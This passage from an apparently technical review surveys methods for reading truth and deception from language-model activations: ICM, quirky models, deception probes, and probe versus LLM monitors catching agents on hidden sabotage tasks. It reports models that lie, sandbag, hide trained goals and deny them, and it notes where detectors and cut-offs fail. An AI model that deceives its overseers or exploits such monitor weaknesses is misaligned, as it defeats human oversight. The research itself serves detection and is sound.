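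Solving for eigenvectors gives a ranked list of directions, and their eigenvalues show how far the top one stands out. One direction stood out clearly on Amazon reviews, but two did on COPA, where the task is to pick the more likely cause or effect. The examples that scored highest and lowest on the top COPA direction showed that it tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction predicted the right answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs.

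This helps identify badly built pairs, but a single dominant eigenvalue only shows that the pairs differ mainly in one feature, which may not be truth. Choosing the second direction on COPA also required either labels or a person to read the examples.

The most prominent feature also depends on the layer. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) trained probes on every layer of several Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Label-free probes improved sharply at a certain layer, which came earlier in larger models of the same family. Labelled probes showed no such jump. They could apparently find the information at earlier layers, where it was not yet prominent enough for label-free probes.

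### Searching for labels instead of a direction

Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation* (2025), introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for labels that make sense together according to the model's outputs, without using its activations. Researchers can then put the labelled examples in a prompt or fine-tune the model on them.

The accompanying paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, scores a set of labels like this:

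score = α × (sum of log probabilities) − (number of contradictions)

Each log probability is the one the model assigns to an example's label when its prompt contains all the other labelled examples. A contradiction is a violation of a simple rule, such as that two different answers to the same sum can't both be true. The table gives invented probabilities for the claims 5 + 7 = 12, 5 + 7 = 13, 6 + 8 = 14 and 6 + 8 = 15, with α at its usual starting value of 50.

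| Labels | Probability of each label | α × sum of logs | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false | 0.9 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, false, false, true | 0.5 | −138.6 | 0 | −138.6 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.99 | −2.0 | 4 | −6.0 |

The middle row shows how ICM improves on CCS. A probe that gave these labels would have zero CCS loss, since CCS scores each pair separately. ICM gives them a very poor score because no single concept fits both sums, so the model can't predict one label from the others.

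In the bottom row, the labels are useless but easy to predict, and they get the best score. Their two contradictions lower the score by only 4 points, even though the formula counts each one twice. ICM therefore repairs contradictions before computing the score. Without the consistency rules, the search nearly always gave every example the same label on Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot responses.

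The search starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label the model assigns the highest probability, repairs any contradictions and recomputes the score. It keeps every change that raises the score and occasionally one that lowers it, which helps it escape a bad start. As the search goes on, it accepts fewer changes that lower the score.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the resulting labels. They used the 8B model for GSM8K (a set of school maths problems) and the 70B model for the other datasets.

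| Task | ICM labels | Benchmark labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63% |
| Which response is better? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | Not given |

ICM may have beaten the Alpaca training labels because each example was labeled by only one person. Five people who tried the blog task got only 60% right, so ICM recovered an ability that a model could hardly have learned from their labels.

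Part of ICM's advantage over CCS probably comes from fine-tuning rather than from a better search, since a model fine-tuned on about 2,000 examples should beat a linear probe on the unchanged model.

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train chatbots. In the original experiment, an assistant built on Claude 3.5 Haiku outperformed a similar one trained on human labels. In a later experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet, the two approaches performed equally well on average. The ICM assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

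ICM can't find a concept that isn't already prominent for the model. Wen and colleagues showed this by defining the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing.

High coherence also isn't specific to truth. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applied ICM to opinion surveys, to infer how people in a given country would answer. Prompts with ICM's labels led to 71.7% accuracy, about the same as the 71.2% with real survey answers. The method brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and lowered accuracy for Brazil. This is useful for predicting opinions, but it means a set of popular misconceptions could also score high on coherence.

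### How much of ICM is necessary?

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that much simpler methods do almost as well. Even showing the model examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between asking it directly and showing it many correctly labelled examples. Random labels don't indicate the right answers, so the examples presumably help by making the task clear.

Their best simple method prompts the model for labels, removes contradictions, and uses the results as examples in the next prompt. Two rounds closed 83–100% of the gap. The method does not directly optimize how well the labels predict each other, though feeding labels back into the prompt may do so indirectly. A linear probe that the group based on ICM's idea of mutual prediction did about as well as CCS.

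They also had trouble reproducing ICM with its official code and the original settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75%, then fell to 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples, and someone without correct labels would not know when to stop the search.

A separate problem is that ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA is not a fully label-free result, because the consistency rule there used the correct labels. The rule required all correct answers to a question to get the same label, and all wrong answers to get the opposite one. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers to a question about the largest European city that isn't a capital. If the model labels one of them wrong, the rule labels all four wrong.

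Simple label-free methods also fell behind when more data was available. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly 10 percentage points, while the simple methods mostly gained nothing and some fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues reason that large amounts of labelled data teach a model something new, while label-free methods can only draw out what it has already learned. They didn't test ICM at this scale.

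### Labels from easier questions

When hard questions lack reliable labels, another option is to train on easy questions and hope the result carries over, which researchers call easy-to-hard generalization. For example, they can train a probe on simple facts and then use it on difficult questions. Such a probe might still track what people think rather than what is true, like Christiano and colleagues' human simulator.

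Canavan and colleagues compared this approach with label-free methods on datasets designed to be difficult for both. They trained their easy-to-hard probe on Marks and Tegmark's "x is larger than y" statements. This is a questionable choice, given how badly probes trained on those statements did on "smaller than" statements. They also tried adding more of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, but early results on the maths problems were similar.

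Training on easy labels didn't solve the problem of prominent distractors. On the LIAR statements, the easy-to-hard probe, like many other methods, followed political leaning more closely than accuracy.

Easy labels did help with imbalanced data, which can disrupt CCS's normalization. Canavan and colleagues tested this with sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmful program. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, the easy-to-hard probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, and no other method exceeded 0.75. On the 8B model the probe reached only 0.67, although CCS could reach 0.75 on that model with balanced data.

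A flaw in the data could have inflated scores on this task. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the harmful ones. A probe could therefore do better than chance by detecting the weaker model's commands.

On maths problems, CCS and PCA got worse when every training solution was correct, as expected, but did as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong. The second result is surprising because, in theory, subtracting the mean should remove the effect of truth when all the solutions have the same label. Perhaps it removes only the average effect, and the remaining difference between blatant and subtle mistakes points in a similar direction to the difference between wrong and right.

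### Questions without a right answer

Some questions are too hard for a model, and others have no factual answer. A good method should give these a middling score. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as views on gun rights, and compared how widely each method's scores varied:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μG − μP)²]

G stands for the maths scores, P for the political ones, and μ for their averages. If both sets of scores have the same average and spread, the result is 50%. If the maths scores have the same average but twice the spread, it is 80%.

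Every label-free and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. CCS had learned to separate maths from politics, which may be due more to the odd mixture than to CCS, as the researchers partly concede. The failure of repeated prompting, which feeds labels back in as examples, is more worrying. Canavan and colleagues report that this method ended up classifying every politically liberal answer as correct. The liberal answers formed a coherent set, and the method had no way to mark a question as not factual.

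### Combining methods

Canavan and colleagues hoped that two changes might improve results. The first was to combine the approaches, for example by training one probe with the CCS loss on hard questions and with labels on easy ones. The labels might then rule out distractors that the label-free search would otherwise find.

The other was to combine many probes, in case truth was among the features they found but wasn't the most prominent. The researchers took 128 or 256 random probes or PCA directions and added up their scores. In one version, they flipped the sign of any probe that disagreed with the running total on most examples. In another, they weighted the probes by their AUROC on easy labelled questions:

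weight ∝ exp[(AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1]

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy questions thus gets about 55 times the weight of one at chance.

These combinations beat the separate methods only some of the time. Combining PCA directions worked on the LIAR statements but failed on online comments, where the combination still tracked toxicity when the prompt was about sexual content. Without labels for the task, nobody could have predicted whether the combination would work.

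## Tests on models trained or prompted to answer falsely

A probe that only reads the answer a model is about to give will look like a truth probe as long as the model answers correctly. To detect such a probe, researchers need a model that gives wrong answers to questions it could get right. Burns and colleagues tried to induce wrong answers with a prefix of absurd answers, but the prefix misled only one of their models. Later researchers fine-tuned models to answer falsely, told them to lie, or gave them a reason to lie. In these tests, probes can often recover the right answer when the output is wrong, but a probe that detects one kind of lie may miss another completely.

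### Alice and Bob

Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer as Alice, who is always right, or Bob, who makes systematic mistakes, depending on which name is in the prompt. In addition problems, Bob believes the first digit of the sum is one higher than it is, so he accepts 3 + 29 = 42 and rejects 3 + 29 = 32. The first version of the paper covers only addition, and a later one has twelve datasets. In one of them, Bob calls a review positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words.

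When the prompt mentions Alice, the model outputs the right answer, so a probe trained on her questions could learn to track either the right answer or the output. When the prompt mentions Bob, the output is sometimes wrong. Mallen and Belrose trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's, using the examples on which the two characters disagree. On these examples, a probe that tracks the right answer gets an AUROC of 1, and one that tracks the output gets 0. Probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the right answer.

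This is less surprising for addition, because a model has to work out the real sum to know what Bob would say. The reviews are a better test, because a model could answer for Bob just by spotting certain words, without working out whether the reviewer liked the film.

Mallen and Belrose also tested easy-to-hard generalization by scoring the probes on questions harder than any in the training data. On hard questions, the model's own answers had an AUROC of 0.87 as Alice and 0.53 as Bob. They measured how much of this gap a probe recovers with the same calculation as Garg's, using 0.53 as the floor and 0.87 as the ceiling, so an AUROC of 0.79 recovers 76%. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts overall and 75% on the harder questions. The table shows the results on Bob's hard questions, averaged over all the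 models except the largest.

| Method | Training questions | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice, easy | 76% |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | Alice, easy | 71% |
| Logistic regression | Alice, easy | 68% |
| Difference of means | Alice, easy | 68% |
| PCA on pair differences | Alice, easy | 54% |
| CCS | Alice, easy | 53% |
| PCA on pair differences | Both characters, all levels | 37% |
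| CCS | Both characters, all levels | 16% |

The last two rows are bad news for label-free search. Training directly on the hard and untruthful cases, which was supposed to be the main advantage of CCS, made it much worse, even though Mallen and Belrose used correct labels to choose the sign. One likely reason is that Alice's questions alone can't mislead the search about the output, because there the output is true. Once Bob's questions are included, "the answer the model is about to give" is a rival feature that also gives opposite verdicts on the two halves of a pair. (On similar models, EleutherAI's VINC-S did only slightly better than a difference-of-means probe.)

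CCS and PCA did have one advantage: they rarely matched Bob's answers instead of the truth. If they did well on Alice's questions, they usually did well on Bob's too. Labelled probes were less predictable, and in later layers they sometimes switched to matching the model's output. Mallen and Belrose therefore recommend using the earliest layer at which a probe gets at least 95% of the way from chance to its best AUROC on familiar data. If the best layer scores 0.98, for example, they would use the first layer to reach 0.956.

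The wording of the prompts also mattered, as it had in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. On Mistral 7B, CCS recovered 67% of the gap when every question used the same template and none of it when the questions used a mixture of templates. Logistic regression on the same kind of contrast pairs recovered 87% with the single template and 83% with the mixture.

Another approach is to detect unusual behaviour without working out the right answer. Mallen and Belrose collected the probe outputs from every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far a new question's outputs fell from that pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94. The detector did worse on the three datasets where fine-tuning had barely changed the model's answers, which suggests that it responds to the model's behaviour and not just to the name "Bob".

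Many of the prompts ask what Bob thinks. A model that answers these with Bob's opinion describes him correctly, so it isn't lying in any ordinary sense. Experiments on quirky models can show that activations contain a correct answer the output doesn't give, but that is different from detecting a lie.

### Two models instead of one

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Linear probes distinguished the activations of the two versions almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.9997. In four of the five models, they did so within the first three layers.

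The probe may be detecting which of the two models produced the activations rather than lies. To check, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies of each model on random subsets of data, with no difference in honesty between them. Probes distinguished these copies with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. The direction that separated them was nearly perpendicular to the one that separated the honest and dishonest versions, which Zolfaghari takes as some evidence that the two signals are distinct. This evidence is weak because each pair of fine-tuned models could differ along its own direction, and two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

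When Zolfaghari reworded the questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. The paper's explanation is that the direction depends on the phrasing. But on four of the models, the same probes scored above 0.99 on MMLU, a set of exam questions phrased quite differently, so dependence on phrasing can't fully explain the drop.

Zolfaghari's experiment doesn't test whether a model fine-tuned on wrong answers still represents the right ones, and Zolfaghari doesn't claim that it does. Quirky models avoid the fingerprint problem because the same weights produce both Alice's and Bob's answers.

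### A false statement or a dishonest speaker

A truth probe should flag a false statement made by mistake, while a dishonesty probe should flag a true statement made to mislead. The probes trained on statements like "Paris is in Japan" are truth probes. The training data for a dishonesty probe has to include speakers behaving in different ways, so the label can depend on something other than whether the statement is true.

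Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues took this second approach in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Each factual statement appears in the training data twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. A logistic regression learns to predict from the model's activations which instruction preceded the statement. It is not trained on the statement's last five tokens, so its input might include "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or false. To score a new reply, the method averages the probe's output over the reply's tokens.

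Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe in situations where a model has a reason to deceive, such as hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation. The AUROC was above 0.96. They reported that, with a cut-off meant to flag only 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies.

That second figure depends on how the code sets the detection cut-off. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce it only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the released code and the method as described. The code chose a cut-off that 1% of individual tokens exceed, but the described method calls for one that 1% of whole replies exceed. With the cut-off corrected, detection on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

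Short replies are one possible reason such a small change could matter so much. Suppose 98 honest replies have 100 tokens each and score 0.1 throughout, while two have five tokens each and score 0.8. A cut-off of 0.2 looks very safe when we count tokens, because it flags only 0.1% of them, but it also flags two of the 100 replies.

Even with the corrected figure, most of the probe's alarms would be false if lies are rare. If one reply in a thousand is deceptive, 100,000 replies include 100 lies. The probe would catch 73 of them but also flag about 1,000 honest replies, so only about one in 15 flagged replies would be a lie.

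### Different lies need different probes

The probe also flags some honest replies. Follow-up work that Natarajan and colleagues cite found that it often flags fiction and role-play, so it may partly detect whether the model is recalling facts or making something up.

Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets of deceptive and honest replies. The average AUROC was 0.689. The probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, 0.518 on deliberate underperformance, and 0.374, well below chance, on a set in which the prompt pressures the model to contradict facts it has learned.

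The activations did contain the information. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of a dataset and tested it on the rest, its AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The difficulty is finding one probe that works on all of them. The researchers trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts that followed the instructions explained only 2.5%.

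They then wrote pairs of instructions for specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. The best single pair raised the average AUROC only to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but they chose using the test results, so 0.797 is an upper limit on what matching the probe to the kind of deception could achieve with these instructions.

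### Flat-earthers and medieval physicians

von Klinski and colleagues, whose other tests showed that lie detectors can track obedience to instructions, also studied models playing characters who hold false beliefs. They collected 8,916 replies from three models. Each model answered the same questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted what the model normally says as an assistant.

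Most existing detectors did well on these replies. However, every false reply followed a prompt that described a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers then removed this shortcut by putting the true and false replies after the same character prompt. The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | Each reply after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt |
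|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Chat statements plus instructed wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe (third row) fell below chance once the prompt no longer revealed the answer, which isn't surprising because its training labels were the instructions. The change of prompt barely affected the plain truth probe in chat format (second row).

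For the probe in the last row, von Klinski and colleagues added yes-no questions that the model was told to answer incorrectly, and labelled both answers by whether they are true. In these examples the true answer is unlikely and goes against the instructions, so the probe can't use likelihood or obedience as a substitute for truth. The same remedy worked for the word "not". The probe never scored below 0.90 on any of the three models.

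A probe that passes tests for known distractors may still have weaknesses that nobody has looked for. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for these distractors but scored only 0.171 when both replies followed the character's prompt, so some other distractor must have affected it.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, asked whether one direction could cover all these cases. They wrote statements that are true or false by definition ("A triangle has three sides"), empirically, logically, within a work of fiction, or ethically. The ethical statements describe behaviour, such as telling a jury the correct information, so "true" means "morally right" for them.

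In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained and tested on the same kind of data had an AUROC above 0.95. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four. But they failed on two kinds of lie, where their AUROC was about 0.55.

The first test was for sycophancy. The researchers asked the model science and maths questions, then asked them again with a short biography of the user, who claims relevant expertise and prefers a certain answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the reply as a lie. This label is debatable, because the opinion of someone with a PhD in mathematics is a reason to reconsider. Some of the switches could be changes of mind, which a probe for lies should not flag.

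For the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user would then expect false statements, so the researchers labelled true statements as the lies. A probe that tracked only literal truth would get every example backwards and score near 0, while one that tracked whether the model met the user's expectations would score near 1. The actual score of around 0.55 matches neither prediction.

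A probe trained on these examples and tested on the five ordinary kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.28. Reversing its predictions would raise the AUROC to about 0.72, so the probe had learned something related to truth, but the labels had flipped the sign.

### Why one probe can still cover everything

A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single dataset. Bürger and colleagues' account of negation suggests how this can happen even if separate probes don't transfer. If facts and sycophancy share one direction but a second direction reverses between them, training on both cancels the second and leaves the shared one.

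Ying and colleagues conclude that poor transfer doesn't rule out a general truth direction. They think models have a spectrum of truth directions, from fully general ones to ones specific to one kind of truth. As further evidence, they found several perpendicular directions that each separated true from false across all the datasets. After removing these, they could still find directions that did so in one dataset but were close to useless in the others.

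However, a joint probe could succeed even if the two distinctions shared no feature. If true and false factual statements differed only in one coordinate, and honest and sycophantic answers only in another, a probe with equal weights on the two coordinates would separate both pairs. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility. The joint probe's training and test examples also came from the same datasets, so its score doesn't measure how well it would detect a kind of lie missing from its training data. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data that is as varied as possible, and warn that the probe may still miss a new kind of deception.

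They also found a formula that predicts almost exactly how well a probe will transfer. For probes with weights w₁ and w₂, it is

similarity = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine between the weights. The result is less mysterious than it looks, because the formula is just the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The second probe was trained on that kind of data and is nearly always right, so a probe that agrees with it will usually be right too. The ordinary cosine does worse because it counts thousands of directions along which the activations hardly vary.

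Post-training, which turns a model that continues text into a chatbot, seems to have made sycophancy harder to detect. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four of the five kinds of truth, leaving out ethics, and tested them on sycophancy. The AUROC fell from 0.74 before post-training to 0.62 after in Llama-70B, and from 0.74 to 0.59 in the 8B model. They suggest that this change may help explain why chatbots are more sycophantic than the models they are built from. The two changes occur together, but the experiment doesn't show that one causes the other.

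### Probing in persona coordinates

Giving a probe fewer coordinates can help keep it from picking up quirks of its training data that make it fail on new data. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, chose the coordinates by having Llama 3.2-3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker. They averaged each character's activations over a shared set of questions, then ran PCA on the averages. The first component separated the honest characters cleanly from the deceptive ones, and the model's default assistant was close to the honest group.

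They then represented each reply by its position along the first three components and trained a probe on those three numbers instead of thousands. On five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, this improved transfer for most pairs of training and test data. Some probes did worse on the kind of data they were trained on, presumably because they could no longer use features specific to it.

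The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them. Even "sycophancy" may therefore be too broad a target for one ordinary probe. However, the test sets are small, and one has only 22 examples. At that size, the AUROC of a probe performing at chance would vary by about 0.13 from sample to sample, so any single result is weak evidence.

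### Lies that the prompt didn't ask for

In most of these tests, the researchers told the model to lie or to play a liar, which can make the results misleading. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for a detector on Llama-3.3-70B, but most of that score came from lies that followed an added instruction. The detector scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on those lies across the 8B and 70B models. On deceptive replies that the models gave without any such instruction, it scored between 0.53 and 0.72.

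Cooney and colleagues tested lies that come from training. Such lies are hard to label, because a model fine-tuned to deny something may not represent the denial as false. They surveyed seven families of existing models with hidden behaviours and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Llama-3.3-70B, the usual base for such models, also gave unreliable answers about its own behaviour. When asked about four hidden behaviours it had never learned, it claimed to have them in 18% to 20% of its answers.

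Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new models that reason in text before they answer, and kept only the false replies where the reasoning showed that the model had the correct information. One of these models reasons that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French. When the user asks whether it knows their gender, it reasons that it does, then denies it.

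The table compares lies that models were instructed to tell with lies they learned to tell in training. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of lies and the share of honest replies that a detector classifies correctly, so random guessing gives 0.50.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
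| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The first probe's AUROC suggests that a badly placed cut-off partly caused its low accuracy. Fine-tuning doesn't fully explain the drop, because the first probe also did no better than chance when the researchers put the gender secret in an ordinary model's prompt instead. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 in that test.

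A language model that read the reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an unfair advantage, since Cooney and colleagues had used the reasoning to select the examples. They also tested the detectors on instructed lies from 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and every detector tended to do better on more capable models. Still, they conclude that no current detector can support confident claims about what a model believes.

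### Detecting sabotage

Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results by using far more training data. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a falsehood that the model could recognize as false. To avoid having to verify what the model believes, they mostly used falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the transcript.

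The researchers tested the probes on agents that carry out computer tasks. In some runs, the agent also had instructions to complete a hidden task that the user hadn't asked for. After each step, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and recorded activations once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They measured suspicion as the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers. The two versions form a contrast pair like those in CCS, but the probe was trained on labels.

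The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on one collection of tasks and 0.980 on another. The best language models that monitored the agents' visible actions scored 0.977 and 0.976, and cost much more to run. The difference in detection was larger at a strict cut-off that gave false alarms at 1% of steps. At that cut-off, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage than Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, did as a monitor.

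The four designs weren't all linear probes. One averages linear probes from several layers, and on most of the larger models it scored within 0.05 of the others. But when Kimi K3 was itself the agent, the averaged probe scored 0.89, while two designs that combine information across layers and tokens scored 0.98. A single direction may therefore not be enough for the most demanding cases.

The agents were instructed to carry out the hidden tasks, so the probes could in principle have detected the instructions instead of the sabotage. Hollinsworth and colleagues partly guard against this by counting the steps before the sabotage begins as innocent even though the hidden instructions are already in the prompt.

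A probe with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at a strict cut-off. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a linear probe that detects falsified claims by agents using tools. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false-alarm rate on neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a 1% rate. It used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed transcripts written by Gemini. Such a probe can detect signs of deception in the text, but it has no access to anything Gemini represented internally but didn't write down.

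### Deception that the text doesn't reveal

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested cases in which the transcript alone doesn't show whether a reply is a lie. For example, two models may both deny having a particular hidden goal when only one of them has it. They used seven of the models from Cooney and colleagues' collection and trained an eighth. With the reasoning removed, their probes separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. The AUROC was lower on the two models with a gender secret, at 0.81 and 0.83.

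This is a large improvement on the June results, but it may not require a probe. The researchers also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two possible answers. This comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight models, and the probe had a median of 0.908. The output probabilities therefore contained about as much information as the probe extracted, even though the models' actual replies were denials.

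The probe did worst on a model trained to make deliberate mistakes in maths, with an AUROC of 0.63. The score rose to 0.93 when the researchers put an example of the hidden behaviour in the context. They think the model may not represent itself as having the goal until something reminds it, in which case its earlier denials weren't knowing lies. A low score alone therefore doesn't show that the probe missed a lie, since the model may not have been lying.

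The eighth model steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaves normally with users on the free plan. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 2% of the same denials to free users, even though the weights were identical. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model plays for free users might be said to "believe" that it has no hidden goal.

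## Whether a truth direction is used by the model and counts as belief

Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe reads by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes, because the probe's accuracy alone doesn't show this. Even a clear change in the output doesn't show that the model believes anything, and researchers disagree about what else belief would require.

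### Adding a truth vector

To test whether a model uses a truth direction, researchers run it on a prompt that contains a false statement. At chosen layers and tokens, they replace the activation x with x + θ, where θ is a vector along that direction, and then run the later layers as usual. If the model uses the direction to track truth, it should now treat the statement as true. Patching is a less specific test, because copying a whole activation from another run changes everything that differs between the two prompts.

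Marks and Tegmark did this with LLaMA-2-13B and 70B. Each prompt gave two statements about Spanish words, correctly marked TRUE or FALSE, and a third for the model to mark. They added θ at the end of the third statement, where patching had changed the answer. They then measured D, the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE:

effect = (D for shifted false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

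Suppose D is −0.4 for false statements, 0.6 for true ones, and 0.35 for false ones after the shift. The effect is then 0.75 / 1 = 0.75. An effect of 0 means the shift changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model marks false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. Subtracting θ from true statements tests the reverse.

| Probe trained on | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
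|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities + negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities + negated cities | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities + negated cities | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Larger than + smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
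| Larger than + smaller than | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Larger than + smaller than | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about cities can change the model's output about Spanish vocabulary, which is good evidence that the model uses something along that direction.

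In the 13B model, difference-of-means directions worked much better than logistic regression directions, even though the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The average effect across all four truth datasets used for training (the table leaves out "larger than" alone) was 0.72 for difference of means and 0.24 for logistic regression. The gap was much smaller in the 70B model, where the averages were 0.83 and 0.79.

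Some of the gap in the 13B model may come from the size of the push. Marks and Tegmark chose the length of θ so that, by the probe's own score, it turns the average false statement into the average true one. For a difference-of-means probe, θ is the whole difference between the two averages. For logistic regression, it is only the part of that difference that lies along the probe's direction:

length of θ = (distance between the averages) × cos(angle between the two directions)

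If the angle is 80 degrees, the push is only 17% as long. Repeating the experiment with pushes of equal length would show how much this matters.

A more accurate probe doesn't always give a better intervention. Training on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, instead of only "larger than", made probes more accurate on the Spanish statements. But in the 13B model, it cut the difference-of-means effects from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53, which surprised Marks and Tegmark.

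The last row of the table is the hardest for Marks and Tegmark to explain. Its direction came from a probe trained on nonfactual text with likely or unlikely endings, and that probe was poor at telling true statements from false ones. Intervening along the direction still had an effect of 0.70 one way and 0.54 the other on the 13B model. They suggest the cause is the close correlation between truth and likelihood in the Spanish statements, but they list the result among the questions they couldn't answer. Running the interventions on the negated Spanish statements, where the correlation is negative, would be a much better test.

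A successful intervention also does not establish what the direction represents. If it represented "most people would agree with this", pushing activations along it would change the model's answers about simple facts in the same way. It could also represent a plan to answer TRUE, though this is less likely, because Marks and Tegmark found their directions using plain statements with no question attached.

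### From answers to behaviour

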